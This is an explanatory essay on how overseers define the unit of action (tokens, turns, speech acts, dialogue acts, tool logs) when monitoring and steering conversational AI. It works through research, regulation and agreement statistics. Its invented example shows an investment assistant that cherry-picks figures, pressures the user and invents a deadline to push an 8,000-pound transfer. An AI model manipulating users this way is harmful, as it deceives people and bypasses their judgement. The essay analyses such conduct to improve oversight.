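# What counts as an action in a conversation when overseeing an AI

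## Why oversight needs a unit of action

Conversational AI systems answer questions, give advice, keep people company and, increasingly, act for them, such as by sending an email or moving money. An overseer is anyone whose job is to keep such a system from harming the people it talks with, such as the company that trained it, a shop or bank that offers it to customers, or a regulator. Overseers do this by monitoring, which means observing the AI's behaviour to detect harm, and by steering, which means changing what the AI does through training, instructions, intervention inside the model, or blocking.

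Somebody has to decide what counts as one piece of behaviour before a monitor can score it, a rule can forbid it or training can reward it. That piece is the unit of action, which an overseer counts, labels, scores or blocks as one thing the AI did. The choice of unit affects much of oversight, starting with the numbers it produces.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates are 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. Both ways of counting are valid, but the share of users is five times the share of messages in the first case and seven times in the second, so no fixed ratio converts one into the other.

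*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) illustrates how specific a monitoring question must be. Its example question is how many conversations per calendar year involve an AI encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, when a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The unit is a conversation. A smaller unit would fit badly because a failure to discourage self-harm cannot be located in a single sentence. The choice of unit also affects the total. A search of the AI Incident Database found 12 matching incidents for 2025, and the estimated number of harms behind those 12 ranged from 10,014 to 110,025.

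Rules also vary in the unit they use. The United Kingdom's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* uses a single statement as its unit when it forbids traders from falsely saying that a product is available only for a limited time in order to get an immediate decision. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that large US banks let outside AI agents look at customer accounts but not move money on their own. The unit of that rule is an operation on an account, regardless of what the agent told the customer beforehand.

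### State, action and policy

An engineer has to specify what counts as an action in order to write down a training algorithm. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, describes any decision-maker in three terms. The state is the information the decision-maker has at a given moment, and the action is what it does next. The policy is its rule for choosing an action in a given state, usually a set of probabilities, written π(action | state). *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022) applies this scheme to systems that book hotels and restaurants. The state is a record of the conversation so far, the action is the system's next contribution, and the system gets a reward at the end if the user got what they wanted.

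For large language models, a "contribution" is usually taken to be very small. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formulation: the state is the prompt plus everything generated so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model itself. Meta's Llama-3 therefore has some 128,000 possible actions at every step, and it takes hundreds of steps in a single answer.

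Other researchers cut the same talk into larger pieces:

- A phrase or sentence. Lubis and colleagues describe "semantic actions" such as *inform(area=centre)*, which stands for any wording that tells the user a place is in the centre. Such actions are compact and legible, but people have to define the list and label the data first, which takes considerable labour.
- A turn, meaning everything one party says before the other replies. *Stratagem* (2026), which trains models on games, treats each complete response as one action. When a reward arrives only at the end, sharing out the credit among thousands of tokens is close to guesswork.
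- A tool call, meaning a structured request by which an AI acts on other software. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) defines actions as operations that face the environment. The model's output there has a block of reasoning and a block holding the action, and only the second counts as doing something.
- A whole trajectory, the course of a conversation or task from beginning to end. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) starts from a set-up in which a long run of assistant outputs earns one reward, attached to the very last token.

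Even what counts as one conversation depends on someone's decision. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 users of ChatGPT and Gemini. Because people change topics within a session, the researchers split longer histories wherever consecutive prompts stopped sharing words. This produced about 395,000 conversations, averaging just under three prompts each. A user who discusses a fund, then a holiday, then the fund again could appear in such data as three unrelated conversations.

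None of these sizes is the true one. They nest. If a turn consists of tokens y₁ to yₙ, then the chance that the model produces that turn is the product of the chances of its tokens:

π(turn | history) = π(y₁ | history) × π(y₂ | history, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | history, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A policy over tokens is also a policy over turns. Examining the model more closely will not reveal whether it "really" chooses tokens or turns, so the overseer must decide which to count as actions.

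For influence on people, the important difference between treating tokens and turns as actions is that a person responds between turns. The person reads, thinks and answers, and the model does not control the answer. Between tokens, nothing happens in the world. The next state is the old state with one token added, which is why Yang and colleagues call the transitions entirely deterministic. *SeeUPO* (2026) contrasts the two schemes and adds that when a task has only one turn, the turn-level version reduces to a "contextual bandit", in which the model makes one choice and receives one reward, and nothing follows. A monitor that scores each reply separately and keeps no record of it treats every conversation as a series of these one-turn tasks.

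### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Harmful influence is a change in a person's beliefs, choices or feelings that either harms them or comes about by bypassing their judgement. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls the first outcome harm and the second process harm. Outcome harm results from the persuasion, as when the person ends up poorer, sicker or more isolated. Process harm lies in how the persuasion worked, and only manipulation produces it. The paper defines manipulation as output that is likely to change someone's mind or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and sound reasons, does no process harm.

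Either harm can occur without the other. Someone who follows good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient, causes an injury without any manipulation. A liar still treats the other person's judgement as an obstacle, even if the lie fails to persuade or happens to lead to a good choice. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites solid evidence on exercise and shames the client's body in the same pep talk.

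Most people presumably care most about outcomes, but these are hard for an overseer to judge because they happen outside the transcript and depend on who is reading. El-Sayed and colleagues note that advice to count calories can bring one person to a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. The process, however, leaves traces in the text. Partly for this reason, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measures process and outcomes separately.

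Lawmakers have not settled on judging an AI only by what it says or only by its effect on people. According to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation applies only if an AI system uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, the technique aims to distort or does distort behaviour, and harm results or is reasonably likely. An investigator therefore needs more than the offending sentence to make a case. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes the view in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that the effect on people's decisions matters most under consumer law, whatever technology produced it.

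### Detecting, steering, hiding

A unit makes influence detectable if observers would mark harmful cases differently from harmless ones, and if different observers would mark the same case the same way. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) used similar criteria to choose which AI behaviours to monitor: each had to plausibly lead to psychological harm, be defined narrowly enough to label reliably, and be visible in a single response.

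A unit makes influence steerable if the overseer can reduce the influence by rewarding, forbidding or blocking the unit. Influence can be detectable without being steerable. An analyst might see from three months of chats that a person has drifted away from their friends and still find no single output to block. A unit can also be easy to control without making influence steerable, since a developer can easily ban the word "today" and leave every sales tactic in place.

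A unit hides influence if the record is the same whether or not the influence took place. Small units do this by leaving out context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary alone but alarming beside something the user wrote earlier, sometimes in a different conversation. OpenAI's remedy was to carry short "safety summaries" from one conversation to the next, which in effect enlarges the unit. In its own tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases where the danger was to others. Those tests concern risk that shows in what users write, not persuasion by the AI, but a monitor looking for slow persuasion in small units would lose the same context.

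Large units of action hide differences between their parts by averaging over them. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* describes GRPO, a common training method that gives every token in a trajectory the same credit. If the trainer scores the outcome highly, a lie in the middle of the trajectory gets as much credit as the honest sentence next to it.

### An invented conversation

All this is easier to judge with an example. The following conversation is invented and short enough to code by hand under any of the units.

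A user of an investment app has 8,000 pounds in a stable fund and tells the app's assistant that they are thinking of moving it to a risky one. They want to ask their sister first. In its first turn (A1), the assistant gives three accurate figures: the risky fund's return over five years, its return last year, and its annual charge. All three favour the risky fund, and the assistant leaves out how far that fund fell in its worst year. The user replies without committing. The assistant asks (A2), "Do you want to still be renting at fifty?" The user hesitates again. The assistant then says (A3) that the offer closes at five today, though there is no deadline. The user says, "Fine, do it." In its last turn (A4), the assistant uses a tool to make the transfer, with the user's approval on record, and says "Done."

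The example deliberately leaves open how the risky fund performs. Even if it doubles and the user ends up better off, A3 would still have been a deception that kept them from talking with their sister. A1 is harder to classify. Every figure in it is true, but El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of harmful persuasion, and the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells firms to avoid misleading customers through what an agent leaves out as well as what it says. A2 could be a fair question about a long-term goal or an attempt to provoke the user on a sensitive subject, and we can't tell which from the words alone.

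The rules described earlier apply to different parts of this conversation. The British ban on false time limits covers A3 but not A1 or A2. The American banks' rule would block A4 if the assistant came from outside the bank, but it would not affect the other three turns. If the user then made the transfer by hand, that rule would have prevented nothing. A trainer who used GRPO and rewarded completed transfers would reinforce all four turns equally, including the false deadline.

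There are four serious candidates for the unit. Speech acts, an idea from the philosophy of language, are what the assistant does in saying something, such as asserting, requesting, promising or warning. Dialogue acts are labels for what each stretch of talk does, such as question, answer or offer, and come from a fixed list. Latent actions are codes or vectors that a model learns from data, without human definitions. The model selects among them and turns its choice into words. An action log is a time-stamped record of tool calls, their inputs and results, and approvals. For this conversation it would have one entry, the transfer.

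People who favour different units disagree about whether a message's form predicts its effect on the reader, and whether harm occurs in single turns or only across whole conversations. They also disagree about whether anyone can tell what a learned unit means, and what happens to a model's behaviour once an overseer starts using the unit to steer it.

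## Speech acts: what the AI does in saying something

When the assistant in the invented conversation tells the user that the offer closes at five, it asserts something false. It also causes the user to move 8,000 pounds. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished what a speaker does in saying something from the effect it has on the listener, and held that an observer can name the first without waiting for the second. He thought philosophers had paid too much attention to sentences that describe the world and too little to those people use to promise, warn, bet, apologise and appoint. An overseer who adopts the speech act as the unit of action describes an AI's output with verbs like these.

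### Saying, doing and causing

Austin distinguished three aspects of a single utterance. The locution is saying certain words with a certain meaning. The illocution is what the speaker does in saying them, and the perlocution is the effect of saying them on the hearer. In one of Austin's examples, a man says "You can't do that." The illocution is a protest. If the other person stops, that is the perlocution, but the man has protested even if the other person doesn't stop.

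Speech acts appeal to an overseer largely because a transcript contains the locutions and often enough context to work out the illocutions. The perlocutions, such as changes to someone's beliefs or bank balance, happen outside the transcript. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives a rough test for telling illocutions from perlocutions, which is that a speaker can perform a speech act by saying that they are doing it. Saying "I promise to call" makes a promise in the right setting, but saying "I hereby convince you" doesn't convince anyone. Persuading, frightening and manipulating all fail the test. An overseer who uses speech acts as the unit therefore records a false assertion or a threat, never "manipulated the user", and has to establish the manipulation by other means.

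The same sentence can be used to perform different acts. "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be a prediction, an order or a threat, and the wording alone doesn't show which. Philosophers call this aspect of an utterance its force. Searle, who developed Austin's theory, wrote the structure of a speech act as F(p), where F is the force and p is the content. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" have the same p but a different F. It matters a good deal to an overseer whether an utterance warns that someone will lose their savings or threatens that they will, but a filter that searches for words or topics can't distinguish the two because it detects only p.

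Austin also described how speech acts go wrong. In a misfire, the act never takes place. A passer-by with no authority cannot name a ship, and a bet that nobody accepts is not a bet. In an abuse, the act takes place but the speaker is insincere, as when someone promises to come to lunch with no intention of going. The false deadline is an abuse, and it could do damage because the assertion was still made.

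*Speech Acts* (Searle, 1969) turns such conditions into something close to a checklist. For an assertion that p, the speaker should have evidence for p, it should not be obvious that the hearer already knows p, the speaker should believe p, and the utterance should count as an undertaking that p is true. Most of these conditions transfer easily to an AI, but the one about belief is harder to apply. An overseer can check whether the product data the assistant received supports a deadline at five, and can judge whether an ordinary customer would take the sentence as a claim that one exists.

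A speaker can also take back an assertion, but not a physical act such as a punch. An overseer who catches the false deadline can have the assistant withdraw it, after which the user is no longer entitled to rely on it. However, withdrawing the claim does not return money that has already been transferred.

### Five classes, and indirect acts

Searle sorted illocutions into five classes. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, give a compact version of the scheme. With examples from an investment app, it runs as follows:

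- Representatives, or assertives, present something as true: "This fund charges 1.2% a year."
- Directives try to get the hearer to do something: "Read the risk warning first."
- Commissives commit the speaker to a future action: "I'll alert you if the price drops." Threats and offers belong here too.
- Expressives convey a feeling or attitude: "Sorry about the delay."
- Declarations change a state of affairs through institutional authority: "Your account is now closed."

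Declarations are hard to identify when an AI can use tools. An AI that says "Your account is now closed" may be closing the account by saying so, or may only be reporting that some software has just closed it.

Speakers often perform one act by performing another. Someone on a crowded train who says "You're standing on my foot" is stating a fact, and is almost certainly also asking the other person to move. Searle explained in 1975 how hearers work this out. A diner who is asked "Can you pass the salt?" notices that the literal question would be pointless, since everyone at the table knows the answer. The diner assumes the speaker has some point and concludes from the setting that it is a request. Because the inference relies on the setting, the same form of words can be a real question elsewhere, as it may be when a physiotherapist asks "Can you lift your arm?"

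People now make indirect requests to chatbots more often than they used to. Šekrst and Karlić compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had chosen to share. They classed "Translate the song" as a direct request, and "I need this song translated", "Can you translate this song?", the fragment "translate song" and bare lyrics with no instruction as indirect ones. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from prompts that name the action the user wants to prompts that leave the model to infer it. More than half the prompts in each year continued an earlier exchange, so anyone classifying them without that context would often have to guess. Consent depends on context in the same way, since "Fine, do it" authorises a transfer of 8,000 pounds only because of the turns before it.

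### What a hearer goes along with

Some of the most effective moves in a conversation are unannounced. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), David Lewis compared conversation to baseball, with a score that includes everything the participants take for granted at that moment. Unlike baseball players, speakers often change the score by acting as though it were already different. If a colleague says "I have to pick up my sister", and you didn't know about a sister, you start taking it for granted that your colleague has one. Lewis called this accommodation. When an utterance makes sense only on the assumption that p, and nobody objects, both sides come to take p for granted.

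Rae Langton saw that accommodation can also carry harmful content. A person who says "Even George could win" asserts that George could win and presupposes that he is a poor candidate. A hearer who answers "No, George couldn't" rejects the assertion but not the insult. To block the insult, the hearer has to interrupt and ask "What do you mean, *even* George?", which takes some nerve and holds up the conversation. The assistant's false deadline works similarly. "The offer closes at five today" asserts a time and presupposes an offer. A user who asks for an extension until tomorrow disputes the time but accepts that there is an offer, and so does a fact-checker who corrects only the time.

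Austin used the term "exercitives" for acts that use authority to change what is permissible, such as an employer announcing that staff may no longer smoke indoors. Mary Kate McGowan argues that ordinary remarks also change what is permissible, even when the speaker has no authority and doesn't intend the change, and even when nobody notices it. Any move in an activity with rules changes which moves are acceptable next. If a joke about a colleague's accent passes without protest, the next such joke is a little more acceptable in that office.

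Suppose the assistant had told the user, "You strike me as someone who makes their own decisions." This is a compliment, an expressive in Searle's scheme, and it contains no threat or checkable falsehood. After it, though, "I want to ask my sister" would sound like backing down. An overseer could record such acts by noting what each utterance presupposes and what it makes harder to say next. But every sentence presupposes many things, most of them harmless, such as that there is a fund or that the user has money. Coders would have to choose which presuppositions to record, and different coders would probably choose different ones.

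### Speech acts in use

Researchers have used speech act theory to define harmful outputs and to predict how conversations develop. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) points out that in research on AI bias, "harm" sometimes means what a system outputs and sometimes what happens in the world as a result. The paper classes the outputs as illocutionary acts and the harms as perlocutionary effects. It deals with representational harms, which arise when a system portrays a social group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists.

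The definitions are more exact than the everyday words:

- Stereotyping presents a group's members as like one another and unlike outsiders, and treats the shared trait as a mark of truly belonging. A sentence that calls gay men unmasculine does both.
- Demeaning marks a group off as different in a way that takes power or standing from it, without making the trait a test of who belongs.
- Erasure smooths away differences that matter socially, as when someone denies that bisexuality is real.

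Stereotyping is usually a representative, a speech act that claims something is true. Demeaning can also be an expressive, a directive or a commissive, and erasure can appear in any of Searle's five classes. A monitor that examined only factual claims would therefore miss a demeaning order or threat.

The taxonomy is weak on how an act relates to its effect. Corvi and colleagues hold that a harmful social hierarchy becomes more entrenched at the moment a system generates the output, while changes in people's beliefs and feelings may come then or later. On that account, no observation could show that a stereotyping output had failed to entrench a hierarchy, because generating the output is enough to produce the effect. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to prevent a system from producing certain representations, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to know whether a reader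 changed their mind.

In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) tested whether speech acts help to predict an observable outcome, a civil online discussion turning hostile. The discussions were between people, not with an AI: 4,188 between Wikipedia editors, 19,578 from a Reddit debating forum and 898 from the software site GitHub. The forecasting model was given only the comments before the first hostile one, and made a new prediction after each comment.

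To get the labels, the researchers gave a language model a list of 50 speech act verbs, plus "other", and asked it to label each sentence with the acts that listeners would take the speaker to intend. A sarcastic "Yeah, you're right" in the middle of a quarrel should come out as disagreeing and criticising. They then compared the model's labels with human labels for 85 sentences, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two labellers after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

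κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the labellers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.53 for the full list of 51 labels and 0.88 when the researchers merged them into five broad classes. However, the broad classes lose the distinctions that an overseer most needs. They group threats with promises as commissives, and can group warnings with neutral information.

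The forecasting models used these labels only during training. The parallel model learned to predict hostility and speech acts side by side from the same text. The sequential model had to base its forecast mainly on the speech acts it detected. The scores below measure how well each model ranked conversations that turned hostile above those that stayed civil, averaged over training sets of different sizes. Guessing would score 50 on Wikipedia and Reddit and about 23 on GitHub.

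| Model | Wikipedia | Reddit | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 64.09 | 66.72 | 57.16 |
| Parallel model without speech acts | 65.35 | 66.90 | 58.49 |
| Parallel model | 66.85 | 67.94 | 66.84 |
| Sequential model | 62.82 | 64.95 | 54.76 |

Speech acts added one or two points on the two larger datasets and more than eight on the smallest. With all 11,802 Reddit training conversations, the text-only model did slightly better. The sequential model did worst on all three sites, so the acts were a poor substitute for the text.

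Speech-act labels helped more when the researchers trained a model on one site and tested it on another. When trained on Wikipedia and tested on GitHub, the text-only model scored 41.55, the parallel model 54.15 and the sequential model 56.63. Software developers and encyclopedia editors use different words when they argue, but they seem to criticise, accuse and refuse in similar patterns. This suggests that speech acts would help oversight most with a new product or an unfamiliar subject, where labelled examples are scarce. Yuan and colleagues caution that language models are unreliable at recognising indirect intentions, so the labels may be noisiest for indirect acts. A shorter list of 18 labels worked about as well as the long one, and they suspect that the forecasting models used the labels as a compact summary and learned little about hidden intent.

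### Honesty rules and kinds of assertion

AI developers have also begun to write rules that depend on the kind of speech act. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and plays a large part in training the model. Its honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true, but not to performative assertions, which both sides understand not to express the speaker's own view. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, mentions playing devil's advocate and playing a character as examples of performative assertions.

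The same false sentence, "The offer closes at five", is a lie in a sales conversation but a line of dialogue in a scene the user asked for, a distinction Austin would have recognised. The difference depends on what both parties know, which a monitor can often find in the transcript by checking whether the user set up the fiction. If a shop gives its assistant a cheerful sales persona but the customer never agreed to pretend, the assistant's claims are not part of a performance.

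A rule covering only sincere assertions would leave large gaps, some of which the constitution fills with other rules. It forbids creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, which covers the assistant's one-sided figures in A1. It also forbids influencing people by exploiting psychological weaknesses, which can apply to A2, "Do you want to still be renting at fifty?", even though a question cannot be false.

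OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a revision in October 2026 that reorganises the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This wording lists subjects on which the model must be truthful, without mentioning kinds of assertion. It also covers the model's reports of its own conduct, so a false "Done" would violate this requirement.

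An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), from October 2025, distinguished lying by commission, which is intentionally making an untrue statement, from lying by omission, which is deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Honesty was a default that the user could lift, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that users can still override rules of that rank. Anthropic exempts fiction because it is a different kind of act, whereas OpenAI's earlier text exempted it because the user gave permission. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as consisting of rules of action and the constitution as more concerned with character, yet on honesty the constitution distinguishes more finely between acts. The false deadline breaks the rule under either approach, since the user neither set up a game nor waived the honesty default.

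### Whether an AI performs speech acts at all

All this assumes that an AI performs an action when it says something, which several philosophers deny. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that language models cannot form the intentions that speech acts require. Löhr quotes their second argument, about sanctions, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. People who assert things put their credibility at stake. Others keep track of it, the speaker is sensitive to that, and losing it is bad for the speaker. On their view, a chatbot fails the last condition because it has no interests, so nothing can be bad for it.

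Reto Gubelmann reaches the same verdict by arguing from the nature of agency. Gubelmann holds that using language is a form of action, that action requires intentions, and that only autonomous organisms have intentions, whereas language models are mechanisms that serve purposes set from outside. Gubelmann does not conclude that their sentences are meaningless. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) reports another of Gubelmann's arguments, that words get their meaning from a community's norms of use and that those norms leave traces in the training data that a model can learn. Together, these arguments imply that when an assistant writes "The offer closes at five", the sentence has its usual meaning, but the assistant has not asserted it.

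Tiehen's *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* argues from causation and takes no stand on whether an AI has intentions. It starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that no system can learn about causes from correlations alone. For example, in church records from Murcia, Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, the probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. In symbols, P(rain | prayer) > P(rain). It doesn't follow that P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain), where do(prayer) means that someone intervenes to make the praying happen. Droughts led people to pray, and droughts also tended to end in rain. Pearl holds that deep learning models learn only correlations like the first relation, never causal relations like the second.

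From there Tiehen reasons that understanding beliefs and desires means knowing what causes them and what they cause, so a model that cannot grasp causes has no concept of belief. On the analysis Tiehen adapts from P. F. Strawson, to assert that it is raining is to utter the sentence intending to cause a belief in the hearer by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. A speaker with no concept of belief cannot form such an intention, so a language model can utter "It is raining" but cannot assert it.

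The argument's first premise looks doubtful for current systems. Pearl's limit applies to a learner that only observes. Developers now also train models by trial and reward, where the model acts and then receives the result, which is much closer to do(x) than to passive correlation. Tiehen also has to explain why models do well on tests of understanding other minds. In one set of results, GPT-4 answered 93% of questions about sixth-order beliefs correctly (I know that you believe that I want you to imagine, and so on), against 82% for people. The proposed explanation is that the models have learned how words like "belief" and "desire" go together without grasping the states themselves. Tiehen concedes that there are alternatives to the Strawsonian analysis on which asserting expresses a belief and need not aim to cause one, and that a model might count as asserting under those.

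Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne propose a category of proto-assertion, which falls short of full assertion. Small children tell people things before they meet every condition that philosophers set for asserting, and Williams and Bayne think chatbots are in a similar position. Philip Nickel, and later Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, treat the chatbot as a proxy. In their view, the company or its engineers perform the speech act through the chatbot and are responsible for it.

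Löhr thinks the proxy view works for simple orders but fails for richer conversation. In one example, a household assistant learns its owner's habits. The owner tells it to turn the oven on at six, the assistant says it will, and the owner comes home to cold food. The manufacturer's technicians find no defect, because the device is expected to make mistakes while it learns, so the manufacturer owes the owner neither a repair nor an apology. Yet someone who accepts a promise is entitled to hold the promiser to it. Löhr concludes that we must either extend our notion of responsibility to cover the assistant or admit that we have no words for what it is doing.

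The argument is more persuasive for cold dinners than for false deadlines. A company that puts an assistant in its app to sell funds can hardly say that the assistant is still learning, and under the British regulator's guidance firms are already responsible for what their agents say and leave out. But Löhr's wider point about commitment is useful whoever turns out to be responsible. If an assertion is false, the hearer has grounds for complaint, and an overseer can often tell from a transcript what those grounds would be.

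Most monitoring, then, does not require settling the philosophers' disagreement. In one of Tiehen's examples, a church uses a chatbot to answer prayer requests. Tiehen allows that its words might match a human's in every circumstance, though on the causal argument it never prays. A parishioner who reads those words will be equally comforted or misled whether or not the chatbot is praying. An overseer can therefore define the labels by how a hearer would understand what the AI says. An output counts as an assertion that p if an ordinary user in that setting could fairly take it as a claim that p and hold the service to it. Yuan and colleagues similarly asked for acts as listeners would perceive them.

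Sincerity is harder to define from the hearer's side, because a lie and an honest mistake can look identical. With an AI, the overseer can begin by checking what information the AI had. Suppose an assistant falsely says that an offer ends at five. If the product record it was given listed that time, someone should correct the record. If the record listed no end time and the assistant supplied one, the fault lies in its training or instructions, and correcting records won't help. The overseer can tell these cases apart without deciding whether the assistant believes anything.

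### Coding the investment conversation

The table codes each of the assistant's turns from the hearer's side.

| Turn | Act on its face | How a user would probably take it | What a coder must find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Three true assertions | Advice to switch, resting on a fair summary | What data the assistant had on the fund's worst year |
| A2 | A question | Pressure to stop hesitating | Whether the user had brought up renting, and what the assistant did with the answer |
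| A3 | An assertion | A warning that waiting will cost something | Whether the assistant had any basis for a deadline |
| A4 | An assertion ("Done") | A report that the money has moved | Whether it has |

A3 is the simplest to code. The content is false, a customer would rely on it, and the overseer can treat the assertion as insincere if the product record shows no deadline. The turn has a second force, since warning that time is short indirectly tells someone to hurry. Both labels help with the repair, because a developer who corrects only the deadline leaves the assistant free to hurry people.

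A coder who checks A1 sentence by sentence finds nothing wrong, because each figure is accurate and supported by the data. The fault appears only when the coder treats the whole turn as one act of recommending. Users who get a recommendation assume that the adviser has mentioned what matters, an expectation that the philosopher Paul Grice counted among the basic norms of conversation, but A1 omits the fund's worst year. Every summary of a fund leaves something out, though, and speech act theory can't settle how bad a year has to be before an honest adviser must mention it. That is a question about finance and fairness, and two careful coders could have reasons to label A1 differently.

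The right label for A2 depends on what follows it. Someone who asks a real question has a use for the answer, so "question" would have been right if the assistant had gone on to ask about the user's housing plans. Instead, the user hesitates and the assistant moves straight on to a deadline, which makes pressure the more likely reading. A monitor that had to label A2 as soon as it appeared would not have had that evidence. It could still have recorded two assumptions behind the question: that the user rents now and, if the question is to bear on the choice of fund, that staying in the stable fund means renting at fifty.

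"Done" in A4 is true, so a coder would record the fewest faults in the most consequential turn of the conversation. The transfer is not one of the assistant's speech acts, and a coder who counts only speech acts would learn of it from the assistant's report. The user's "Fine, do it" succeeds as a directive, although it rests on a false belief that came from A3. The best time to intervene is therefore between A3 and A4. An overseer who catches an unsupported deadline at A3 can have the assistant withdraw it while the money is still in the stable fund and the user can still ring their sister.

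## Dialogue acts: labelling each turn from a fixed list

Since the 1990s, computational linguists have labelled turns in conversation from fixed lists, and they call the labels dialogue acts. They draw up a list, write a manual that tells coders when each label applies, and check whether different coders apply the labels the same way. A company can use this method when its assistant produces millions of turns a day, too many to analyse each one as closely as a philosopher would. Many of the labels come from Austin's and Searle's speech acts, but the people who drew up the lists mostly wanted data for training machines, and they gave up some subtlety to get labels that students could apply quickly.

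### From transcript to labels

Coders first divide the conversation into utterances. *Coding Dialogs with the DAMSL Annotation Scheme* (Core and Allen) defines an utterance as a run of one speaker's words that does the same thing throughout. For example, "we'll get that couch, how about that end table?" is two utterances, a decision followed by a suggestion. A description of three legs of a train journey is one utterance, because every clause serves the same purpose.

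The coder then labels each utterance. DAMSL, short for Dialog Act Markup in Several Layers, has three layers of labels. Forward functions describe how an utterance affects the rest of the conversation. The speaker may state something, ask for information, direct the hearer to act, suggest an option, or make an offer or commitment. Backward functions describe how the utterance relates to what came before, for example by accepting a proposal or answering a question. The third layer records features such as whether the speaker is discussing the task or the conversation itself ("What did you say?").

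With layers, one utterance can carry several labels. Core and Allen objected that speech act theories generally allowed only one, or two if the act was indirect. If someone says "Let's finish the report today" and a colleague replies "Okay", a single-label scheme has to label "okay" as a kind of informing, like "It is raining". In DAMSL, the same "okay" can show understanding, accept the proposal and commit the colleague to the work. The scheme also labels how far a response accepts or rejects an offer. Someone offered a book and its review may accept both, take only the book, turn down the review, promise to think about it, or stall by asking what they cost.

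### Agreement beyond chance

The last step is to test whether the labels mean the same thing to different coders. Raw agreement is a poor test when a label is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 of an assistant's turns, looking for false urgency. Each marks 10 turns, and they agree on 90 of the 100. If each had scattered 10 marks at random, they would both mark a given turn with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both leave it unmarked with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance alone therefore gives agreement of 0.82. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is therefore far lower than the raw agreement:

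κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

The 90% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because the coders must have marked only 5 of the same turns as manipulative, and each must have marked 5 more that the other did not. Both would tell an overseer that there were ten manipulative turns, but they would agree on only five of them.

Core and Allen met the same problem with real data. Four students, working mostly in pairs, coded 604 utterances from conversations in which one person planned rail shipments and another played the part of a computer assistant. They agreed 88% of the time on whether the speaker was making an offer or a commitment, but kappa was only 0.15, which Core's *Addendum to Coding Dialogs with the DAMSL Annotation Scheme* found was not statistically significant. Kappa was 0.66 for statements and 0.76 for answers. By the standard Core and Allen cite, a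 kappa below 0.67 doesn't support even tentative conclusions, and kappa must be above 0.8 for a label to be reliable.

### Whose turns the schemes label

*Switchboard SWBD-DAMSL Shallow-Discourse-Function Annotation* (Jurafsky, Shriberg and Biasca, 1997) adapted DAMSL to telephone conversations. Eight linguistics students labelled 1,155 five-minute calls, about 205,000 utterances, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.80. They used 220 tags, but 130 of these occurred fewer than ten times each, so the researchers merged the tags into 42 classes.

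The labels are very unevenly distributed. Plain statements make up 36% of utterances, murmurs such as "uh-huh" 19% and opinions 13%. Offers, options and commitments together account for 109 utterances out of 197,489, or about one in 1,800. A sales assistant would presumably make more offers than people chatting on the phone, but most of the labels in a general list still describe routine ways of keeping a conversation going.

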